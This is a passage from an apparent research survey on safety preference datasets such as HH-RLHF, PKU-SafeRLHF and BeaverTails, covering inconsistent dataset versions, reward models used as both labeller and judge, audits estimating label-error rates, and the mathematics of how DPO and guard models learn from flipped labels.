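The benefits of shared data depend on groups using the same data when they use the same name. Papers on PKU-SafeRLHF often use different versions. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K to train a model that can shift its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness on request. Cherednichenko and Klypa used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 examples despite its name. Deng and colleagues describe a version with 83,400 entries.

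| Paper | Dataset named | Amount used or described | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | 8,000 for training, 2,000 for testing | Random split |
| Cherednichenko and Klypa | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | About 27,000 | Pairs rebuilt from safety labels |
| Deng and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | 83,400 entries | Safety-related prompts selected |
| Xie and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 8,000 for training, 2,000 for testing | Random samples |
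| Cherednichenko and Klypa | HH-RLHF | 50,000 pairs | Filtered |
| Zhou and colleagues | BeaverTails | 8,000 for training, 1,500 for development, 500 for testing | Own split of a 10,000-pair subset |

Papers can report different dataset sizes even when they use the same data. The full PKU-SafeRLHF has 166,800 comparisons, exactly twice the 83,400 that Deng and colleagues report, so they probably used the same release and counted each pair of responses once instead of twice.

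The same name can also refer to different collections. Deng and colleagues tested their models on what they call the HH-RLHF red-teaming dataset and cite Bai and colleagues' paper. But the size they give, 38,961 attacks, matches the separate collection that Ganguli and colleagues described.

Changes to the labels matter more than size. Cherednichenko and Klypa built their pairs from the safety labels rather than the annotators' preferences, so a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one. This prevents unsafe responses from being marked "chosen", but discards the annotators' preferences between two safe or two unsafe responses. A model trained on the rebuilt pairs learns a simpler rule than one trained on the original preferences.

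Another difficulty arises when groups make their own training and test splits. If two groups each randomly set aside 2,000 of the same 10,000 examples for testing, about 80% of the first group's test examples will be in the second group's training set. Neither group can then use its own test set to evaluate the other's model fairly, even though both would describe their data in the same words.

These differences make it hard to compare results across papers. Deng and colleagues found that DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF reduced unsafe responses from Llama 2 7B only slightly, from 28.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 25.7%. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that it cut successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 39.1% to 3.2%. A reader who knew only that both papers used DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF might think one of the results was wrong.

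The two experiments share little apart from those words. They used different base models, test prompts and pairs. Deng and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 1.5, fifteen times the original value, and Cherednichenko and Klypa cite earlier work in which DPO performed worse once $\beta$ reached 1. The weak result may therefore be due more to the settings than to DPO or the data.

The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. Deng and colleagues used two guard models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, to assess the same responses from Llama 2 7B. The table shows the share of responses that each guard model classified as unsafe on Anthropic's red-teaming prompts and on Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline.

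| Training | Anthropic, Llama Guard 2 | Anthropic, MD-Judge | Do-Not-Answer, Llama Guard 2 | Do-Not-Answer, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.2% | 29.2% | 31.7% | 14.0% |
| DPO | 17.5% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 9.7% |
| Online DPO | 6.9% | 26.6% | 8.6% | 8.1% |

MD-Judge flagged more of the DPO model's responses than Llama Guard 2 did on the Anthropic prompts, but far fewer on Do-Not-Answer. On the Anthropic prompts, online training produced about 60% fewer unsafe responses than ordinary DPO according to Llama Guard 2, but only 10% fewer according to MD-Judge. Whether the extra computing seems worthwhile could therefore depend on which of the two a paper uses.

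For a comparison to hold, a paper therefore has to report:

- the exact version of the dataset, ideally with a link to the files;
- which examples it used for training and testing;
- any filtering, relabelling or rebuilding of pairs;
- the base model and any earlier fine-tuning;
- the judge, including its version and instructions.

The training settings belong in the paper too, as the two values of $\beta$ show. Publishing the processed data covers the first three items. Cherednichenko and Klypa write only that they "filter 50K pairs" from HH-RLHF. That description wouldn't be enough to select the same pairs, but they also link to their data.

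### Reward models as the standard of truth

Some researchers reuse a dataset's reward models along with its examples. Ji and colleagues released two such models with BeaverTails, a reward model for helpfulness and the cost model for harm. Zhou and colleagues used both to test MODPO, a version of DPO that balances two goals. The experiment had four steps:

1. They took 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails and set aside the annotators' preferences.
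2. The two released models scored the responses, and the scores decided which response in each pair counted as more helpful and which as more harmless.
3. They trained chat models on the new preferences, giving the two goals six different weightings.
4. The same two released models scored the responses of the finished chat models.

Using the released models is a sensible way to test a training method, because they give researchers goals that they can measure exactly and apply to thousands of responses at almost no cost. Zhou and colleagues used them to test whether MODPO could reach a given balance of goals as well as reinforcement learning does. MODPO did at least as well and took less than a third of the GPU time.

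The experiment can't show whether the chat models became safer, because the released models act as both teacher and examiner. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the harmlessness score that the cost model gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$, with higher scores for safer responses. This score equals the response's true harmlessness $h(x,y)$ plus an error $e(x,y)$. The average score in the final test is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[e(x,y)]$$

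where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test prompts and the chat model's responses. Training pushes up the total. It can do so by making responses safer or by producing more of the responses that the cost model wrongly likes, and the final score looks the same either way.

Suppose the cost model in the diary example wrongly rates declining as less safe than the advice to put the diary back at the same angle. It will mark that advice as the better response in the training data, and the chat model will learn to give it. The cost model will then give the chat model a good score for that advice in the test, so the experiment will not reveal the mistake.

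Such mistakes may be common, since the cost model disagreed with the annotators on about a quarter of the test pairs. It probably agreed with them more often on these 10,000 pairs because it had been trained on the full dataset, but relabelling must still have reversed some of their choices. Some reversals may have corrected annotators' errors and others may have added new ones, but the experiment treats all of them as correct by design.

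Zhou and colleagues also ran a version with the original human preferences. Two OpenAI models judged the results, GPT-4 for harmlessness and GPT-3.5 for helpfulness, and MODPO again compared well with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence because the judges hadn't supplied the training labels. The evaluation still wasn't fully independent of the Peking University project, because Zhou and colleagues adapted the judging instructions from its code. They list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

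Reward models play an even larger part in the 2026 experiments by Xie and colleagues, which use a form of online DPO. The chat model generates two responses to each prompt, and reward models determine which is better for each goal. The main training stage therefore uses the prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF but not the annotators' choices, which can affect it only through reward models trained on them.

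Xie and colleagues then scored the finished chat models with public reward models, which they call "evaluation oracles". They list only one set of reward models, so they probably used the same ones to choose the training preferences. If so, the comparison with their closest competitor, which also learns online from reward models, is still fair. But a higher harmlessness score would mainly show that their method is better at optimizing for those reward models.

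Repeating an experiment with the same shared data can't reveal errors in the original labels, no matter how many times other groups do it. If the reward model learned a mistake from the annotators, each repetition will reward the same mistake. To find it, someone has to go back to the examples.

### One audit for many users

When many developers share a dataset, one group can check it for everyone. Everyone who trains on HH-RLHF can use what Chehbouni and colleagues found by reading 4,200 of its chosen responses. If 200 developers had each trained on a private dataset, checks of the same size would have meant reading 840,000 responses, and most developers would probably have skipped the check.

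However, popular datasets aren't always checked quickly. Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022, and Chehbouni and colleagues believe their 2024 study was the first external audit of any preference dataset.

Software can reduce the work of checking labels. Zhu and colleagues released a program that flags labels that disagree with those of similar texts. They estimated how much work it would save a reviewer looking for toxic comments wrongly labelled as harmless in Civil Comments, assuming that 3% of all comments had this error. The reviewer would find a little over half of the errors by checking the flagged comments, about 4.4% of the dataset. Finding as many by reading comments at random would mean checking about 47% of the dataset, so the program would save roughly 90% of the work.

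That figure depends heavily on the assumed 3%. If 6% of comments had the error, random checking would find mistakes twice as fast, and the saving would fall to about 82%. Conversations also take longer to read than comments, and people disagree about them more, so the saving on safety datasets could be quite different. But even a much smaller saving would be worthwhile when hundreds of groups can use the results of one group's work.

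An audit only helps people who use the version of a dataset that the auditors examined. Before looking for errors in HH-RLHF, Zhu and colleagues split each preference pair into two separate conversations and labelled the chosen one harmless and the rejected one harmful. As they point out, the split itself created wrong labels, because a chosen response may only be the less harmful of the two. Anyone training a guard model on the split data needs the audit's corrections, but they may not be needed for training with DPO on the original pairs.

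Finding an error in a shared dataset doesn't fix it for existing users. A model trained on a wrong label stays affected until someone retrains it, and people who have downloaded the model may keep using the old version even then. Derived datasets also have to be corrected separately. If the Allen Institute for AI corrected a label in WildGuardMix, the old label would still be in the data used to train Roblox Guard, and PolyGuardMix would need its own correction in 17 languages.

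New projects can also miss corrections that already exist. Zhu and colleagues' program, published in 2023, covers HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and an earlier PKU-SafeRLHF release. Both 2026 papers that used HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF for training describe how the data was sampled, filtered or rearranged, but neither mentions checking the labels for errors.

Corrections also make old and new results harder to compare. If the owner of a dataset silently replaces 5% of its labels, a new method may seem better than DPO only because it used the corrected labels. The owner can avoid this by giving the corrected dataset a new version number and keeping the old version available. Researchers can then rerun the older methods on the corrected labels. This takes a few GPU-hours per model and costs far less than the relabelling did.

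## Label errors and how audits find them

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF range from about 7% to 39%. All use the same public files, so the spread mostly reflects what each audit counted as an error. Some auditors looked for labels that conflicted with those of similar texts. Others read the examples, or had a language model read them, and recorded disagreements with the labels.

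BeaverTails has written guidelines, so an auditor can check its labels against them. HH-RLHF has no such guidelines for harm, because Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. An "error" in its harm labels therefore means that the auditor disagrees with the crowdworker, and a different auditor may find different errors.

Random label noise is much easier to find than systematic label noise. Random noise occurs regardless of content, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button, so the errors stand out from the correct labels on similar examples. Systematic noise is concentrated in certain content, as when annotators can't tell a real drug recipe from an invented one.

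### Comparing labels with those of similar texts

The program that Zhu and colleagues released in 2023 needs no correct labels to start from. It assumes that texts with similar meanings deserve the same label. The researchers describe annotators' mistakes with a noise transition matrix $T$, whose entries are

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{recorded label } j \mid \text{true class } i)$$

Suppose annotators mark 10% of safe texts as harmful and 20% of harmful texts as safe. With "safe" as the first class, the matrix is

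$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Perfect labels would give the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The credibility score $\Psi$ measures how close $T$ comes to it:

$$\Psi = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2K}}\,\lVert T - I \rVert_F$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each error rate appears twice in $T - I$, once as a surplus and once as a shortfall, so the example works out as

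$$\Psi = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.04}{2}} \approx 0.84$$

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because labels assigned by coin toss would score 0.5 and only labels that are always wrong would score 0.

Nobody knows the true classes, so the program estimates $T$ from how often neighbouring texts have the same label. Suppose half the texts in the example are harmful. Annotators would then mark 45% of all texts "harmful". They would mark both a text and its nearest neighbour "harmful" 32.5% of the time, and a text and its two nearest neighbours 25.7% of the time. If every label were correct, these three figures would be equal. The figures give three equations for three unknowns: the two error rates and the true share of harmful texts. Only one solution has labels that are right more often than wrong.

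To find individual errors, the program gives each text a score based on its neighbours' labels. A "safe" text gets a low score if only two of its ten neighbours are also "safe". The estimated matrix determines how many low-scoring texts to flag. In the example, 18% of the texts marked "safe" are really harmful, so the program would flag the 18% of "safe" texts with the lowest scores.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as errors |
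|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness half | 15.11% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming collection | 12.36% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% |

People checked only some of these flags. Individual cases can be convincing, such as a BeaverTails answer that an annotator marked "unsafe" although it only said there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books.

But the assumption that similar texts deserve the same label is unreliable for conversations. The question about reading a sister's diary makes up most of the text whether a refusal or advice follows it, yet the two versions deserve opposite labels. The problem is especially awkward in HH-RLHF because, after Zhu and colleagues split its preference pairs, each "harmless" conversation had a "harmful" twin that was identical up to the last reply. The program could easily treat that difference in labels as an error.

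Checking a label against those of similar texts can also miss errors that the texts share. If annotators always mark a certain kind of harmful answer "safe", similar texts will have the same wrong label. The share of labels flagged could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of errors.

### Reading the examples

Chehbouni and colleagues began their audit of HH-RLHF by reading 400 conversations to work out a set of categories. They counted a chosen response as acceptable if the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Only 11.8% of the 4,200 responses in the main sample were acceptable, and 43.7% were harmful.

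A harmful response is correctly marked "chosen" if the rejected response was worse, so the 43.7% is not an error rate for the preference labels. An auditor has to read both responses to find a wrong preference.

The figure does indicate wrong labels once someone splits the pairs into separate conversations. If 100 pairs all have correct preferences but 44 of the chosen responses are harmful, the pairs contain no errors. Splitting them into 200 conversations and marking every chosen one "harmless" creates at least 44 wrong labels, or 22%. Zhu and colleagues' program flagged only 15.11% after this kind of split, so it probably missed many. When wrong labels are this common, a text's neighbours often have them too.

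*CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of BeaverTails and ToxicChat that used a guard model to find possible label errors. The model checked texts against safety policies from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the researchers reviewed those it flagged as violations despite the dataset's label. They changed a label only if three people all agreed with the model's reasoning. The flip rate was 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for ToxicChat.

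Requiring three people to agree is strict, but they were reviewing the guard's argument, which may have swayed them. The audit also used policies other than BeaverTails' own. An invented account of an election is safe under BeaverTails' guidelines, so an auditor applying a policy against election misinformation would flip a label that was correct under the original rule. Because the audit looked for violations that annotators had missed, its flip rate doesn't cover harmless answers marked "unsafe".

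The larger BeaverTails release offers a rough check of its own, because Ji and colleagues had several annotators label the same answer, and the annotators agreed 81.68% of the time. If each annotator had the same chance $e$ of a random slip on every answer, two of them would agree with probability

$$e^2 + (1-e)^2 = 0.8168$$

which gives an $e$ of about 10%. Taking the majority of three labels would cut this to about 3%. That only works for random slips, though. Annotators who apply the same questionable guideline will agree with each other, and a majority vote will keep their answer. Users of the smaller release, with its single labels, don't have even this option.

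### Testing labels against a model's predictions

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, also started from similar texts, but measured how those texts change a language model's prediction. Their audit of the HH-RLHF training data had six steps:

1. They found the 15 most similar prompts for each record. A record here is a preference pair with its label.
2. They showed a model, Qwen3.5-9B, the conversation with both responses in random order, and noted how probable it considered the recorded choice.
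3. They repeated this with one of the 15 neighbours, including its recorded choice, placed in front as a worked example.
4. They averaged the change over all 15 neighbours and compared it with the averages for the neighbours themselves.
5. They flagged the 8,500 records (5.3%) with the most unusual results.
6. They paired each flagged record with the neighbour that had lowered its probability most, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro decide whether either label was wrong.

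The change in the third step is a difference of logarithms:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the conversation with its two responses, $y_i$ is the recorded choice, and $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the same for the neighbour. If the probability of the recorded choice falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the change is −0.69. A large fall means the choice goes against the pattern in similar conversations. A large rise can also be suspicious, because it mostly occurs when the model initially gave the recorded choice a very low probability.

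In one conversation from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is all right to drive. The response labelled as preferred suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected response recommends a bus or an Uber. Gemini concluded that this label was wrong, and most people would agree. In a neighbouring conversation, a user wants to cheat their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the preferred response is a refusal.

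In the training data, Gemini found an error in 41% of the pairings, which came to 3,873 flawed records. The flagged record itself contained an error in 32.4% of cases, about twice the 14.9% rate among 1,490 records chosen at random. The audit took 9.7 GPU-hours and 8,500 calls to Gemini, whereas checking every record would have taken 160,800 calls.

The 3,873 records are 2.4% of the training data, but the search was narrow. If 14.9% of all records are wrong, the data contains about 24,000 errors, and the audit found about a sixth of them. This projection is rough, because a smaller random sample of 350 records had a fault rate of 19.7%.

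It also depends on Gemini's verdicts, which nobody checked against new human labels. When Song and colleagues resubmitted 99 pairings, Gemini changed its verdict on nine. A bigger problem is that Gemini and the crowdworkers followed different instructions. Gemini was told to look for accurate, helpful and clear responses, put harmlessness above helpfulness, and leave close calls unchanged. Workers in the harmlessness half only had to pick the more harmful reply. The errors Gemini reported include choosing a reply that breaks off mid-sentence or asks needless questions. That may well be a mistake in the helpfulness half, but it could be the correct choice in the harmlessness half.

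### Errors in the test data

A wrong label in a test set penalises a model for choosing the better response. Song and colleagues applied their method to the 8,552 HH-RLHF test pairs and flagged 450. Gemini confirmed 191 errors. The error rate was 31.5% for flagged records, compared with 18.4% for random ones.

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairings. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38 of them.

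Gemini found an error in 38% of the pairings, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%. Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to strictness, but the models must also often disagree about which labels are wrong. If they differed only in how bad a label had to be before they called it wrong, Llama would find every error Claude found, and Gemini every error Llama found. All three would then give the same verdict on about 87% of the pairings. They did so on 48%, not far above the 33% expected if their verdicts were unrelated.

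The 38 unanimous cases are the most credible. Song and colleagues also had three chat models choose between the responses, and these models rejected the recorded label in 87% to 95% of the 38 cases, compared with 35% to 39% across the whole test set. The lower range is close to the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that the judging models and the chat models may share biases from similar training. A person could reread the 38 pairs in an hour or two, which would be a useful check.

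Test errors also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, and a model picks the better response with probability $a$, whether or not the label is wrong. Its test score is

$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $e$ at 18.4%, a perfect model would score 81.6% and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 75.3%. The ten-point difference shrinks to about six, but the better model still scores higher. Systematic errors are worse because they can change the models' ranking by giving points to a model that has learned the workers' mistakes.

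### Reward models as auditors

A reward model can check a preference dataset with very little compute, since it only has to score both responses in each pair. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained one on all of HH-RLHF's original labels. It scored the rejected response higher in 25% of the pairs, so they flipped those labels and treated the resulting labels as correct in their experiments.

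This check is partly circular, because the reward model had learned from the labels it was checking, including any mistakes that many workers shared. The 25% also depends on how long the model trains, since with enough training it can memorise even the wrong labels and would then flag almost nothing. Xu and colleagues' flips probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, judging by a chat model they trained on each version, but that is weak evidence about whether any single flip was correct.

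Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, avoided much of this problem by using eight high-scoring public reward models instead of training one on HH-RLHF. At most three of the eight agreed with the recorded choice in 25.8% of pairs, and none agreed in 7.1%, so the choice of threshold alone changes the estimated error rate more than threefold.

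The models rejected labels much more often in the harmlessness half, where at most three agreed with the label in 39.0% of pairs, compared with 21.0% in the helpfulness half. Yeh and colleagues had three annotators reread 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. In the harmlessness half, the annotators often judged both responses bad. A reward model cannot indicate that both are bad, so which one it scores higher may mean little.

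*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate of label errors. It used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that disagree with a classifier's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 1.44% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The size of that gap probably depends more on the type of label than on how careful the annotators were. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they evidently counted each response separately. A classifier that sees a "chosen" response alone has nothing to compare it with. Cleanlab flagged an even larger share of SHP, another dataset of pairwise choices, at 47.77%. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the three datasets in which annotators or models had graded each response. PKU-SafeRLHF is one of these, since its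 severity levels apply to single responses.

The 1.44% doesn't prove that the PKU-SafeRLHF labels are correct, either. Cleanlab gives higher scores to labels that are easy to predict, and those could include any consistent mistakes GPT-4 introduced when it helped with the labelling.

### Estimates for HH-RLHF side by side

| Auditor | What was counted | Counted if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Single conversations, harmlessness half | The label clashes with those of similar conversations | 15.1% |
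| Chehbouni and colleagues | Chosen responses, harmlessness half | The response is harmful | 43.7% |
| Song and colleagues | Random training pairs | Gemini considers the choice clearly wrong | 14.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs | A reward model trained on the same labels prefers the rejected response | 25% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Pairs | At least five of eight reward models don't prefer the chosen response | 25.8% |
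| Yeh and colleagues | Pairs | None of the eight prefers the chosen response | 7.1% |
| Pan and colleagues | Single responses | Cleanlab flags the label | 39.0% |
| Anthropic's researchers | About 320 test items | A researcher disagrees with the worker | About 37% |

The rows that count pairs are the relevant ones for anyone training on the original pairs. The two lowest figures in those rows, 7.1% and 14.9%, come from tests that count only clear mistakes. Anthropic's researchers had to pick a response even when the two were about equally good, so their 37% must include many close calls. Between 7% and 20% of the preferences are probably plain mistakes, and many more could reasonably have gone either way. The uncertainty is large because models produced most of these estimates, and people reread only small samples.

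### Disagreement without error

Yeh and colleagues' annotators explained their choices, and these explanations help show why labels are unreliable. Of the pairs where no reward model agreed with the recorded label and most annotators also disagreed with it, 64% were simply mislabelled. In one, a user who already had board games in mind asked for other date ideas, and the chosen response suggested board games again.

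Where the three annotators disagreed, mislabelling explained only 2% of the cases. In 37%, they had different standards for a good response. In 29%, they valued different things, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste, such as what to do on a trip. Relabelling would not settle such cases, because a new annotator would only add another opinion, and an auditor who changed the label would be replacing one person's taste with another's.

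In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters always have an opinion to record. They looked for people who had rated the same or very similar items more than once. One person rated an assistant's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one 100 and the other 0.

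The second example comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found that 35.7% of the comparisons were inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

The 18.6% measures how much the verdict depends on who is rating. It is not an error rate for PluriHarms, nor is it direct evidence about the four datasets. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the others made the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise. But part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly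 every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, even if they read carelessly.

Consistency checks also miss annotators who understand the task differently. If one annotator takes "harmful" to mean illegal and another takes it to mean offensive, each can label consistently and they can still disagree on half the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend clearer instructions in such cases, but would keep the disagreement in the data when annotators understand the task the same way and hold different values.

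HH-RLHF is hard to test for consistency because the most widely used preference datasets rarely record the same person rating the same item twice. A new dataset could include a small set of repeated items with little extra work.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called GuardZoo by relabelling 32,460 samples from nine datasets, including 6,939 from WildGuardMix and 4,425 from BeaverTails. They merged the datasets' harm categories into 15 and had three small commercial models label every sample. The models disagreed on 12,327 samples (38%), and people decided the labels for those.

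The 38% comes from comparing the three models with each other, not with the original labels, so it is not an error rate for the older datasets. The models counted as agreeing only if they gave the same safe or unsafe verdict and, for unsafe samples, exactly the same set of categories. Two models could both label a text unsafe and still count as disagreeing because one listed violence and the other listed violence and hate speech. Such disagreements were probably common, since 35% of the unsafe samples ended up with several categories.

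Mo and colleagues accepted the other 20,133 labels because all three models agreed. This saved much human work, but any bias the three models share went into the benchmark uncorrected. Song and colleagues' unanimous verdicts carry the same risk.

### The gap for WildGuardMix

No independent audit of WildGuardMix's labels seems to have appeared by December 2026. The best evidence is still its makers' own check, in which a majority of human annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of the labels, depending on the task. GuardZoo includes WildGuardMix samples, but sorting them into new categories does not check their original labels.

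The only other relabelling on record is even less informative. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025), from the guardrail company FutureAGI, describes combining the WildGuardMix test split with ToxicChat, other public collections and private data. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels, nearly always from a violation to acceptable. The WildGuardMix test split has fewer than 1,800 distinct prompt-response pairs, less than 4% of that total, so its labels could be much better or worse than average. FutureAGI had also sorted everything into toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection, so some of the changes may reflect a poor fit with these categories rather than mistakes by the original annotators.

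A basic audit of the WildGuardMix training set would cost about $600 if three people each labelled the same 400 random items at 50 cents per label. For an error rate near 10%, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The annotators would have to use WildGuardMix's own definitions of harm and not see GPT-4's labels. A separate sample of adversarial prompts would be worth the extra money, since GPT-4's labels are most likely to be wrong there.

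## What models learn from wrong labels

A model can train on thousands of wrong labels and still rank most responses correctly, because random errors largely cancel out. But when errors are concentrated on content the model can recognise, it learns them like any other pattern. An estimated 15% or so of HH-RLHF's preferences are clearly wrong, but one can't tell much about the damage from that figure without knowing where the errors are.

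### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer the response that declines to help with the sister's diary. Recording errors then flip each choice with probability $e$, swapping "chosen" and "rejected". The dataset will mark declining as chosen in two cases: the judge preferred it and nothing went wrong, or the judge preferred the other response and an error flipped the choice. If $p$ is the true probability of preferring it, the recorded probability is

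$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$ this is 0.74. Declining is still labeled the better response more often than not, so a reward model trained on enough such pairs will score it higher, but by a smaller margin. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score gap of 2.20, and 0.74 to a gap of 1.05.

Label noise also increases the amount of data needed. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies each preference probability's distance from 0.5 by $1-2e$, so detecting a weak preference takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the recorded probability is 0.5 whatever the judges think, so more data doesn't help. Above 50%, the preference order reverses. For this reason, theoretical work such as *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026)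 assumes a flip rate below 50%.

That assumption can fail for part of a dataset even when it holds for the whole. If 10% of the labels are wrong in nine-tenths of a dataset and 60% are wrong in the remaining tenth, the average error rate is 15%. But in the bad tenth, a response that should be preferred 90% of the time is recorded as preferred only 42% of the time, so a model that learns the data well will favour the wrong response there.

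Pan and colleagues express the same problem as a training loss. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the label on text $x$ is wrong, the expected loss on that text is

$$(1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss against the true label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ the loss against a wrong one. Where $\rho(x)$ is high, reducing the loss mostly means fitting the wrong labels. Their formula covers single graded responses, so it applies to guard models too. If annotators mark 60% of harmful answers about some drug as safe, a guard that fits the data perfectly will give such answers a 0.4 probability of being harmful and let them through at a threshold of 0.5.

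If nothing in the text distinguishes the mislabeled tenth of the examples from the rest, the model can only learn the average, which mostly reflects the correct labels. Errors are dangerous when they correlate with an easily detected feature, such as a topic, a word or the length of a response.

### How DPO weights a flipped pair

In DPO, the loss on one pair depends on a margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one:

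$$m = \beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are again the probability ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $1 - \sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ change, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

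The bracket gives the direction of the update, which makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ gives its strength. If the model already leans towards the chosen response, $m$ is positive and the update is weak. Flipping the label reverses the sign of $m$, so the same pair then produces a strong update in the wrong direction:

| Model's margin in favour of the better response | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is flipped |
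|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) point out in *PLC-DPO* that DPO turns a wrong label into a direct gradient on the model. But a large weight doesn't always mean the label is wrong, because the formula gives a large weight to any pair with a low margin, including correct pairs that are hard for the model.

The extra weight on flipped pairs doesn't normally make the model favour the worse response. Suppose 20% of many similar pairs have flipped labels. Once the model's margin in favour of the better response reaches 1.39, each correct pair has a weight of 0.2 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.8. There are four times as many correct pairs, so the effects of the two groups cancel out and the margin stops growing, with the better response still ranked higher. If 60% of the pairs are flipped, the margin settles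 at −0.41, and the model favours the worse response.

This balance depends on the model treating similar pairs alike. But a large model can also memorise individual pairs, and memorising the flipped ones reduces the loss most. The model can memorise more of them with each additional pass through the data, which is a reason to be careful with long training on old preference data.

When a guard model is trained with cross-entropy, a wrong label affects a confident, correct prediction more than a correct label does. If the model gives a harmful text a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the gradient with respect to the logit has a magnitude of 0.1 if the label is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong.

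### Adding flips on purpose

The simplest way to test how well a model tolerates wrong labels is to flip labels at random and train on the result. In 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* did this with reward models of different sizes and found little change in performance until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% of labels flipped. UltraFeedback is a general preference dataset labelled by a language model.

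| Base model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 88.6% | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 90.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9% | 84.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92.7% | 90.7% | 93.6% |

These percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. If Llama 2 7B's best accuracy on HH-RLHF were 70%, 78.9% of that would be 55%, only five points better than guessing. The chat version did much better on HH-RLHF, but Meta had already used nearly all of that dataset to build the reward models used to train it.

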